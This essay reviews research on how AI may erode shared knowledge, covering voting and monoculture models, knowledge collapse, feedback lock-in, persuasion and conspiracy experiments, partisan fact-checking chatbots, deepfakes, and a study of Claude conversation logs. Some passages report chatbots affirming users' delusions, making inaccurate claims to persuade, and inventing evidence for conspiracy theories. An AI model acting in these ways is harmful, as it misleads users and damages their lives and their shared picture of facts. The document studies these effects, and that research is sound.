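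This result requires that the loss from acting alone exceed the gain from acting together. With the power companies' payoffs, a chance of 0.497 would be enough to justify acting. The result also requires people to follow a very long chain of reasoning, and Rubinstein himself found it hard to believe that a player who had seen seventeen messages would hold back. A more modest practical lesson is that an AI assistant that privately passes on a government warning to each user may leave everyone informed without creating the common knowledge that a public broadcast would.

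Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin studied the opposite danger in 2002, that people rely too much on what everyone has heard. In their model, each person wants to be close to the truth and also close to what others do. Let *r* be the importance of matching others, from 0 to 1, and let *a* and *b* be the precision of public and private information (precision is one divided by the variance of the error). People then give public information a weight of

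*a* / (*a* + *b*(1 − *r*)).

If public and private information are equally precise and matching other people's choices does not matter, people give public information a weight of one half. If *r*, the importance of matching, is 0.75, the weight rises to 0.8. People follow the public source more than its accuracy justifies because it helps them predict one another, and its errors then affect everybody's choices.

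This can leave people further from the truth than if they had no public source. For example, with *r* at 0.75, private precision of 16 and public precision of 1, the average squared error rises from 0.0625 to 0.08. But by the same formula, improving a public source can do harm only while private information is more than eight times as precise as the public source. Lars Svensson argued in 2006 that the model therefore usually favours transparency. An AI that knows more than any of its users is well outside the harmful range. However, the users may together know more than the AI does, and nobody in Morris and Shin's model pools that knowledge.

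### When everyone copies the same answer

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, is about pooling. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with two possible answers. Each is right 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least 51 of them are right is

Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.6*ᵏ* × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻*ᵏ*, summed from *k* = 51 to 101,

which is about 98 per cent. Individual mistakes mostly cancel out.

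Now suppose all 101 people copy one AI that is right 80 per cent of the time. Each person's accuracy rises from 60 to 80 per cent, but the majority's falls from 98 to 80 per cent, because every vote now repeats the AI's answer. No individual has reason to regret using the AI, although the group is wrong about ten times as often as before.

This can happen even if only some people copy. If 21 people copy the AI and 80 think for themselves, the majority is right about 86 per cent of the time. The 21 vote as a block, and when the AI is wrong the others usually fail to outvote them. The AI's opinion is useful evidence, but the best way of combining all the evidence would give it the weight of between three and four of the original voters, rather than the 21 votes it gets here or the 101 it gets when everyone copies.

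The result reverses if the AI is right more than 98 per cent of the time, because it then beats the original majority. It also reverses if the voters follow enough independent AIs. If they divide evenly among three AIs that are each right 80 per cent of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. With nine such AIs, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, which matches the original majority.

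The effect of relying on one AI also depends on how independent and accurate voters were before. Real voters were never fully independent. If they had previously taken their answers from three newspapers, each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority would have been right only about 65 per cent of the time, and one AI that was right more often than that would have been an improvement. Condorcet's result also reverses if people are usually wrong. When 101 independent voters are each right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time.

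Different AI brands may not give independent opinions. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a study of simulated freight markets, reviews evidence that separately deployed models make the same decisions about the same individuals. It also cites experiments in which language models kept making similar choices even when the payoffs rewarded differing, while human players learned to differ. In the study's own simulation, the AI agents' actions affected prices, capacities and ratings. The agents agreed strongly on the first day, but how long they kept agreeing depended on the market's institutions, not on which models took part. Shared error is less dangerous where mistakes soon show up in a price or a rating.

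Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, explain why organisations might all adopt the same algorithm even when this leaves them worse off. For example, two firms might each hire one of three applicants, one good and two equally poor. The firms choose in random order. Each firm's own recruiter ranks the good applicant first 50 per cent of the time, second 30 per cent and third 20 per cent. An algorithm available to both firms does slightly better, with 53, 28 and 19 per cent.

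If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the good applicant whenever it ranks her in the top two, which is 81 per cent of the time. If both use their own recruiters, the first firm to choose hires her half the time. When it misses her, the second firm's recruiters assess the remaining two applicants independently and pick her 65 per cent of the time, so together the firms hire her 82.5 per cent of the time. Yet each firm improves its own chances by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both switch and end up slightly worse off.

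Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm creates this trap. They assume that the firm choosing second benefits from an independent ranking and is better off when the first firm chooses less accurately. A sufficiently accurate algorithm removes the trap. If it ranked the good applicant first 60 per cent of the time and second 25 per cent, the firms would hire her 85 per cent of the time and both would gain.

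The loss in the example is only 1.5 percentage points, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which measures the loss in Kleinberg and Raghavan's setting, concludes that monoculture is "not that bad". Raghavan and Brian Hedden re-examine the objections in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026). They accept that many different algorithms beat a single one of similar quality, because a varied set pools more information and gives unfamiliar candidates more of a chance. But they add that a single "ensemble" of the varied algorithms can do at least as well and often better, though they leave open whether anyone could build one in practice. They also suggest that a single algorithm might make discrimination easier to detect, since every outcome comes from one ranking.

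In Condorcet's example, everyone could copy one AI without losing accuracy if that AI took a vote among nine independent systems. People can also be both accurate and coordinated if they judge separately and then announce the result publicly, as in a secret ballot. An AI can count the votes without harming the voters' independence, but it may destroy that independence if it advises every voter beforehand.

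### Knowledge that nobody renews

Condorcet's model covers a single vote on one question. Over decades, AI could also reduce the knowledge available to society, because people who get good answers without studying may stop producing the knowledge that later answers depend on. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this process.

In the model, good decisions need two kinds of knowledge. A doctor, for example, needs general knowledge of how a disease works and specific knowledge of her patient, which is useless without the general kind. Studying a case produces both. The doctor benefits from what she learns about her patient, but her small contribution to medicine mostly benefits others, so she ignores it when deciding how hard to study. AI advice about the patient therefore gives her less reason to study. In the basic version of the model, the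 AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which also goes out of date as the world changes.

In slightly simplified notation, the stock of general knowledge *X* changes from one generation to the next according to

1/*X*ₜ₊₁ = 1/(*X*ₜ + *c*ₜ) + *s*,

where *c* is what the present generation contributes and *s* is how fast knowledge goes out of date. If *s* is 0.1 and every generation contributes 5, the stock stays at 5. If contributions fall by nine tenths, to 0.5, the stock shrinks to 2 and stays there. People know much less than before, but knowledge has not collapsed.

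The stock can collapse only if contributions keep falling as it shrinks. They do fall in the model, because studying a patient is less useful to a doctor who knows little medicine. How far they fall depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort drops when its reward drops by 1 per cent. When the stock is near zero, shrinking it to a tenth of its size cuts the contributions needed to maintain it to about a hundredth. If the elasticity is above 4, effort falls further than that and the stock drains away. At an elasticity of 6, for example, effort falls to a thousandth. At 2, it falls only to a tenth, which is enough for the stock to recover.

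Below that line, more accurate AI still lowers the stock of knowledge, but the damage is reversible. Without the AI, any society with some knowledge left would return to its former level. Above the line, the loss can become permanent. A society with enough general knowledge can sustain it as long as the AI is not too accurate, but a society that falls below a certain threshold eventually loses all of it. More accurate AI raises the threshold, and past a critical accuracy every society loses all its general knowledge, however much it had at the start. If the stock has already fallen below the threshold that applies without any AI, even a complete ban on the AI would not restore it.

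An elasticity of 4 is high, since it means that a 10 per cent fall in the reward for learning cuts effort by about a third. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critical appraisal of the model, points out that nobody has measured this elasticity, on which the result depends. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar themselves note that professional standards can lower it, since medical schools require years of study whatever the immediate reward. Collapse would also require a higher elasticity if general knowledge depended less on effort. If halving effort reduced contributions by only about 30 per cent, the elasticity would have to exceed 8.

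The assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge is weakest in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. In an extension of the model, AI supplies some general knowledge, so the stock can no longer fall to zero, although more accurate personal advice still reduces it. In another extension, AI also helps people pool what they know, but general knowledge still vanishes as the AI becomes ever more accurate, unless pooling improves quickly enough to make up for the lost effort. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap. Grandparents teach their grandchildren, and Robbins argues that including them would change the stability results.

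Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar call their analysis purely theoretical. Their related evidence is falling activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions in public, and a similar pattern on Wikipedia. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* puts the decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow at 25 per cent. The model predicts a decline like this, but programmers may know as much as before and write less of it down in public. The figure also doesn't show whether the elasticity is above 4.

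Two remedies follow from the model. Regulators could deliberately make personalised advice less accurate, temporarily suspending it first if the stock needs rebuilding. This is politically infeasible, according to the appraisal. A government that told hospitals to use a worse diagnostic system would struggle to defend the policy. The second remedy, better sharing of what people learn, would be easier to defend, and in the model it always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely.

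### Whose knowledge the AI repeats

AI can distort shared knowledge even if people go on contributing. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model people who repeatedly average their own group's views, other groups' views and the output of an AI that learns from everyone. With *a* for the AI's output and *m* for the weighted average of the beliefs it trains on,

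*a*ₜ₊₁ = *ρa*ₜ + (1 − *ρ*)*m*ₜ.

A low *ρ* means that the AI updates quickly.

Suppose a majority group makes up two thirds of the population, and everyone's information is equally good. The majority's information should then count for 67 per cent of the final consensus. If people mostly listen to their own group, it might count for 76 per cent without any AI. With *ρ* at one half and people giving the AI half the weight in their beliefs, an AI that draws 90 per cent of its training weight from the majority raises this share to 86 per cent, while one that trains on both groups in proportion to their size lowers it to 69 per cent, close to the ideal of 67. A single AI can therefore offset some of the excess influence the majority gains when people mostly listen to their own group.

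The main theorem concerns designers who do not know exactly how divided a society is or how much each group relies on AI. If the AI updates slowly enough, some choices of training weights improve on a world without AI in every plausible case, but if it updates too quickly, essentially none do. Requiring improvement in every plausible case is a demanding test, and an AI that fails it may still help in most cases.

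In the model, each local AI learns about a topic from the people with first-hand information. Replacing these separate AIs with a single global AI makes people worse informed about at least one topic. The local AIs' advantage follows largely from the assumption that they learn from the right people, which a local AI trained on rumours would not do.

People in this model always end up agreeing, even when their shared belief is partly false. But the error is permanent only because nobody receives new evidence after the start.

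### Beliefs that come back as evidence

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) finds that people can become permanently wrong even when new evidence arrives at every step. In its model, one AI and *N* − 1 users try to estimate the same quantity. Each user combines her own regular measurements with the AI's belief, which the AI forms from all the users' beliefs. Users treat the AI as an independent source, although its belief partly repeats what they told it. They therefore count their own beliefs twice, pass the inflated confidence back to the AI, and then count it again.

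Let *λ*₁ be the weight the AI gives to each user's belief and *λ*₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's. False beliefs become locked in if

(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ > 1.

With 100 users and both weights at 0.09, the result is 0.81, so the echo fades and everyone eventually learns the truth. With both weights at 0.11, the result is 1.21, and each round trip between the users and the AI multiplies the echoed confidence by that amount. After fifty round trips, the confidence from the earliest measurements has grown nearly 14,000-fold. New measurements add only a fixed amount each time, so they can never outweigh the early errors.

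Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak because tiny weights are enough to meet it when there are many users, but this holds only if the weight the AI gives each user stays the same as the number of users grows. An AI that averaged its users' beliefs would give each a weight of about 1/(*N* − 1). The condition would then reduce to *λ*₂ > 1, and lock-in would occur only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. In a footnote, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people likewise tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

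Using several AIs would also help if each learned only from its own users. Two AIs with fifty users each would lower the figure from 1.21 to about 0.6. Developers could also stop training on users' beliefs, which would set *λ*₁ to zero, but people might still spread the AI's views among themselves. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, argue that AI-generated language can feed back through society whether or not anyone retrains a model. They distinguish this from "model collapse", in which AI systems deteriorate by training on their own output. They cite work reporting that developers can avoid model collapse by keeping real data alongside synthetic data.

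Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 agents, all played by the language model GPT-4.1-Nano, debated four topics, including population decline. The agents repeatedly consulted an authority, played by the same model, that had learned its views from them. On every topic, the agents' opinions converged near one end of the scale. This is weak evidence about people, because the agents were copies of one model, were instructed to trust the authority, and received no new facts.

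Their test on real data used WildChat, about 838,000 conversations between 167,062 users and older versions of ChatGPT. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three version changes they could test, as it would if newly trained models were feeding users' ideas back to them. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six estimates pointed towards less variety after version changes, but only two, neither of them on the main measure, were statistically significant.

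Qiu and colleagues call these results early-stage evidence and acknowledge that something else may have caused the changes. People may also write about a narrower range of ideas without believing anything false. A more direct test would measure *λ*₂, which researchers can begin to estimate from how far people move towards an AI's view after talking to it.

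## Experiments on whether AI changes what people believe

A single conversation with an AI can move people's opinions by 10 points or more on a scale from 0 to 100, but most of the shift disappears within months. Experimenters measure the shift by asking people how much they agree with a statement before and after a text chat with an AI that argues for one side. The results are better evidence that AI can change people's opinions than that it can make them lose a shared reality, because people can change their minds about a policy and still accept the same facts as their neighbours.

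### More persuasive, less accurate

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models, covering 707 political issues. Participants had to complete only two exchanges but averaged seven, which took about nine minutes. The conversations moved opinions by roughly 9 points and were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same AI.

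The experiments also compared ways of making a model more persuasive. Post-training, which is further training after a model has learned from a large body of text, increased persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent. In the most successful method, the model drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one most likely to persuade. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as that of a much larger commercial model.

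Changing a model's written instructions, known as prompting, made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling models to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw out their views first, worked less well than telling them only to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual, the use of AI that many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

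The methods that worked best made the models include more factual claims in each conversation and tended to make those claims less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate. But when the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent.

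In the conversations that the study's analysis predicted would be most persuasive, the AI made about 22 claims, and 30 per cent of them were inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16 per cent were inaccurate. Each of those conversations therefore contained about six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

False claims matter more to shared reality than persuasion alone. Suppose a town is considering a bypass, and one campaign uses an AI that persuades people with accurate traffic figures. The town may end up more divided over the bypass, but both sides can still agree on how many lorries pass the school. Now suppose each campaign picks whichever AI persuades best, and each AI gives its audience half a dozen false claims about the traffic. Overall support for the bypass might not change, but the two sides might no longer agree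 on the facts they need to settle the question. This could happen without either campaign intending to lie, because they measured only how persuasive the AIs were and not how accurate.

The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy does not always hold, however. Training models to imitate earlier persuasive conversations made their claims about 5 percentage points more accurate but did not make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims therefore seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, and a developer might be able to reduce the falsehoods without losing much persuasive power. The experiments measured participants' opinions about policies, not whether they came to believe the false claims they heard.

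### Against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI and skilled people persuade others. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants and were preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their plans before collecting data. They did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. In three of the experiments, the partner argued for one of ten British policies, and a control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

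| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation but became only about 1 point more persuasive, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

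The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and pace. Normally the AI wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI was more persuasive mainly because it supplied more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods, since their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

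This explanation fits the evidence well, but it does not explain why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The limit changed both the length and the speed of messages, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. If volume is the main cause, the advantage might be smaller in speech, because listeners can take in fewer words a minute than readers.

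The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers increased it by about 7p. The canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to nearly 12p, so it is less certain that the AI was over three times as effective than that it raised more. The results may not apply to larger sums or to canvassers working face to face.

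In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. Among the 2,782 people who re-rated their opinions five to ten months after a conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The two results are compatible if opinions drift back steadily, although the studies involved different people and models.

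### For and against conspiracy theories

Support for a policy depends on values as well as facts, so experiments on conspiracy theories test AI's effect on shared reality more directly. In the first of these, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that conversations with an AI made people less confident in conspiracy theories, and that the effect was still present two months later.

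In January 2026, the same three researchers and several colleagues released a study testing whether AI could instead strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. The current version, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, the researchers allowed the AI to invent evidence.

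The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. On average, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when it debunked it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o was also about as effective at promoting the theory as at debunking it, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9.

These shifts give a very rough estimate of *λ*₂, the weight people give an AI's belief in the lock-in model. Participants began at about 55, so those who heard the debunking moved 22 per cent of the way towards 0, and those who heard the promotion moved 30 per cent of the way towards 100. People would move this far if they gave the AI's view between 0.28 and 0.43 times the weight they gave their own. Both figures are well below 1, the level at which errors become locked in when an AI averages its users' beliefs.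 But they are far above the tiny weights that are enough for lock-in when the AI gives each user a fixed weight and has very many users. The participants had also chosen a subject they were unsure about, and firm believers would probably move less.

Debunking did produce large shifts more often, moving 16 per cent of participants by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent for promotion. Promotion more often left people thinking that the theory might contain some truth. That may still damage shared reality, because mild doubt among many people could do more than firm disbelief among a few to make people less sure that others accept a fact.

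After the AI had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have misled them. A second AI with the full transcript then rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started, so the harm was reversible. But the conditions were unusually favourable because the correction came within minutes and addressed exactly what each person had heard. Someone misled at home may never learn of it. Ethics required the researchers to correct everyone straight away, so nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

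In the third experiment, the researchers added a simple safeguard by telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Promotion then raised belief by only 4.6 points, while debunking still lowered it by 11. Promotion was weaker partly because, in about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the AI did not really try and often argued against the theory instead. In the rest, it could still mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which fact-checkers who assess one claim at a time would miss.

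The fourth experiment tested newer models. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points. Whether an AI spreads false beliefs therefore depends heavily on its developer's decisions, which can change with the next version.

Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking reduced the share willing to post in support of the theory by 24 percentage points. Promotion raised it by at most about 9 points, and that increase could be due to chance. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe, perhaps because a false post could embarrass them. If so, a private falsehood might spread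 less easily from person to person than a correction, though concern for reputation wouldn't restrain automated accounts.

### Fact-checkers that take sides

People may prefer an AI that shares their politics, and if each side's AI supplied different facts, the two sides would no longer share a reality. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested this with 705 Americans and two chatbots built on GPT-5.1. One chatbot searched left-leaning news outlets and adopted a left-leaning outlook, and the other did the same on the right. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines, half of them false, on a five-point scale. They then questioned a chatbot about each headline and rated their trust in the headline again.

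In the first experiment, every participant used both chatbots. Trust rose by an average of 0.93 points when the chatbot confirmed a true headline and fell by an average of 0.78 when it rejected a false one. The chatbot's politics made little difference. The main exception was that trust rose less for true headlines favouring the other party if participants thought the chatbot was also far from them politically.

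In the second experiment, participants chose their chatbot. About 89 per cent of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64 per cent of conservatives the right-leaning one, but both groups still moved towards the truth when the chatbot was right. People can therefore choose sources that match their politics and still believe the same facts, provided that those sources agree on the facts. The two chatbots mostly agreed because both had instructions to cite independent fact-checkers where possible, and they judged between 80 and 91 per cent of headlines correctly. A partisan chatbot without that instruction might be much less accurate.

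Participants also followed the chatbots when the chatbots were wrong. In the first experiment, trust in a true headline fell by 0.96 points when the chatbot wrongly rejected it, slightly more than it rose when the chatbot correctly confirmed it. Trust in a false headline rose by 0.45 points when the chatbot wrongly confirmed it. A chatbot that always gave a definite verdict would raise trust in true headlines on average as long as it was right a little more than half the time. But the chatbots gave highly consistent verdicts on the same headline, so nearly everyone who asked would get the same error, as in the Condorcet example.

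He and colleagues did not test how long the changes lasted. Participants gave their second rating straight after reading the chatbot's verdict, and no control group re-rated the headlines without a chatbot. Some of the change may therefore come from participants repeating the answer they had just read.

### Dismissing real evidence as fake

AI can also weaken shared reality by giving people an excuse to reject what is true. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a guilty person gains because convincing fakes exist. A politician caught on camera taking a bribe can claim the video is a deepfake, a realistic fabrication made with AI.

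*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as a problem in probability. Let *g* be the share of recordings of this kind that a voter believes to be genuine. Suppose a detector catches a share *s* of fakes and wrongly flags a share *f* of genuine recordings. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a recording is genuine once it has passed the detector is

*g*(1 − *f*) / [*g*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *g*)(1 − *s*)].

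The dividend is one minus this probability. Suppose the detector catches 80 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine recordings. To a voter who thinks that 95 per cent of such recordings are genuine, a recording that passes still has about a 1 per cent chance of being fake. If she thinks that half are fake, that chance rises to 17 per cent. The politician benefits from her doubt even if she overestimates how common fakes are, so exaggerated warnings about deepfakes can help him too.

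Unforgeable digital signatures would remove doubt about signed recordings but increase doubt about unsigned ones. If 80 per cent of genuine recordings were signed and half of all recordings were fake, an unsigned recording that passed the detector would be genuine only 49 per cent of the time. A bystander who filmed a real crime on a phone too old to sign recordings might struggle to convince anyone that the footage was genuine.

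In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested how voters react when politicians call real scandals fake, using five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real scandals involving four politicians. Some then saw an invented statement in which the politician called the report fake, while others saw an apology, a plain denial or no response. Some of the statements calling a report fake stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and others blamed political opponents.

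Both kinds of statement won support when the scandal was reported in writing. Calling the report fake worked better than apologising or staying silent. It worked at least as well as a plain denial but not clearly better, so some of the benefit may come simply from denying the scandal. In another experiment by the same researchers, a fact-check removed the gain in support.

The statements mostly failed against video evidence. They did not generally reduce trust in the media or consistently make people doubt that the scandal had happened. Some supporters may have accepted the denial as a reason to stay loyal without changing their view of the facts. That would harm accountability but do less damage to shared reality.

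Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) later found a liar's dividend for video as well. They showed people one of two videos of potentially scandalous incidents involving a politician, followed by either a false claim that the video was a deepfake or an apology. People rated the politician's leadership higher after the false claim than after the apology, because they mistook the real video for a fake. This is closer to a loss of shared facts than anything Schiff and colleagues found. But the experiment is not a strict replication. An apology admits the offence, so the comparison combines the benefit of lying with the harm of confessing. People may also have become more willing to doubt video since the earlier experiments.

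People's trust in video also makes fake videos more dangerous. In an experiment with 2,085 people, Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found that fake videos of a scandal seriously damaged an innocent politician's reputation, while text-only fakes did not. Crudely edited videos did as much harm as AI-generated ones, so AI may matter mainly by making such videos cheaper to produce. In an experiment reported in PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, most of the harm faded within a week. If people learned to distrust all video, these fakes would do less harm, but guilty politicians could more easily dismiss genuine videos.

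### From paid participants to a whole society

The people in these experiments agreed to take part and were paid, but most voters are busy with other things. Both persuasion papers describe attention as a major obstacle, because long conversations full of information persuade best and are the hardest to get people to have. If a campaign got 5 per cent of adults to have a conversation that moved them 13 points, average opinion would move by only 0.65 points. At the rate of fading found in the 2026 follow-up, about 0.1 points would remain after five to ten months. A shift of 0.65 points might still matter in a very close vote held the next day.

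Rival messages would reduce the effect further. None of these experiments had two AIs argue opposite sides of a question with the same person at the same time. The nearest equivalent is the corrective conversation in the conspiracy experiments. The second AI was more persuasive there, but it spoke last and came with a warning about the first. In an ordinary campaign, both sides would have AI and neither would reliably have the last word. Their effects on opinion might largely cancel out, but people would still have heard the false claims each side made.

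However, AI may not need a campaign to get people's attention, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics. Most of those chatbots have no instruction to persuade anyone, so the laboratory figures probably overstate the effect of one ordinary conversation, though they may understate the effect of years of conversations. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, while frequent users changed theirs less. Frequent users may have learned to be cautious, or people who were already cautious may use AI more.

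Repeated conversations could shift someone's opinion much further than a single one. Suppose each conversation moves a person 10 points in the same direction and 40 per cent of any shift remains after a month. The total shift would level off at about 17 points with one conversation a month and about 50 with one a week. The twentieth conversation would probably move someone less than the first, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future research.

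## What has been observed in chatbot logs, on social media and in elections

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting the user's picture of reality. Unlike participants in the persuasion experiments, these users brought their own questions, and the researchers had not told the AI to change anyone's mind. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, co-wrote the paper that set out the gradual disempowerment argument.

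### What counts as distortion

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated several risks in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. These included "reality distortion potential", the chance that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, and the risk that users hand moral judgements or personal decisions over to the AI.

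A conversation counted as mild if Claude let a wrong statistic pass, moderate if it backed a questionable belief, and severe if it confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. Since a risky conversation may do no harm, Opus also searched the moderate and severe conversations for signs of "actualised" distortion, such as a user thanking Claude for opening her eyes to a conspiracy and then acting on the belief.

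Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 per cent of sampled conversations, or about 1,140. Actualised reality distortion appeared in 0.048 per cent, or about 720. Some of those 720 were rated moderate rather than severe, so the figures do not show that most severe conversations ended in a false belief.

Sharma and colleagues then ask what the rate would mean for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day:

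100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 conversations a day.

The same calculation gives 48,000 conversations a day with actualised distortion. Sharma and colleagues consider 100 million conversations a day a conservative assumption, because ChatGPT alone has more than 800 million weekly users. But the calculation also assumes that other chatbots and their users behave like Claude and its users, and the researchers expect large differences. About 40 per cent of Claude conversations concerned software development, and fewer than 1 per cent of those had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A chatbot that people use mainly for personal advice might therefore have a much higher rate. The number of people affected would be lower, since one troubled user may have several such conversations a day.

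Most often, the AI agreed too readily with what the user already suspected, usually about what another person thought or felt. It seldom invented facts. A woman might ask whether her boyfriend's silence means he is seeing someone else, and get a confident answer from a chatbot whose only information about him is what she has typed. In some of the worst cases, Claude affirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were stalking them, over dozens of exchanges, and treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof. Some users ended relationships, moved away or confronted the supposed conspirators, and most of those who acted on such beliefs continued to hold them.

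This is a small version of the echo in the lock-in model, and it resembles the "atomised" future in which each person is isolated with one AI. These delusions can ruin lives, but a society can probably cope with many different private delusions more easily than with half the country sharing one false belief about an election. The study does not count false beliefs about public affairs separately.

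### Trends, ratings and a model as judge

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. Signs of actual harm also increased in summer 2025 but declined towards the end of the period.

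The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it took months, and a change caused by the models alone should have appeared at once. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude. Or people may have had fewer ordinary complaints to submit as the models made fewer obvious mistakes, which would have made personal conversations a larger share of the ratings. A shift towards personal topics cannot fully explain the rise, because the rates also rose within those topics.

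Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, and to those where the transcript showed that they had adopted a false belief. People who had sent a message Claude wrote for them and regretted it gave lower ratings, presumably because they knew something had gone wrong. A company can therefore use ratings to find advice that users regret, but it needs another way to detect false beliefs that users have adopted.

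Training an AI to win approval might make this worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 prompts written to tempt Claude into such behaviour. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change the share of harmful ones, so the preference model neither strongly rewarded the behaviour nor corrected it.

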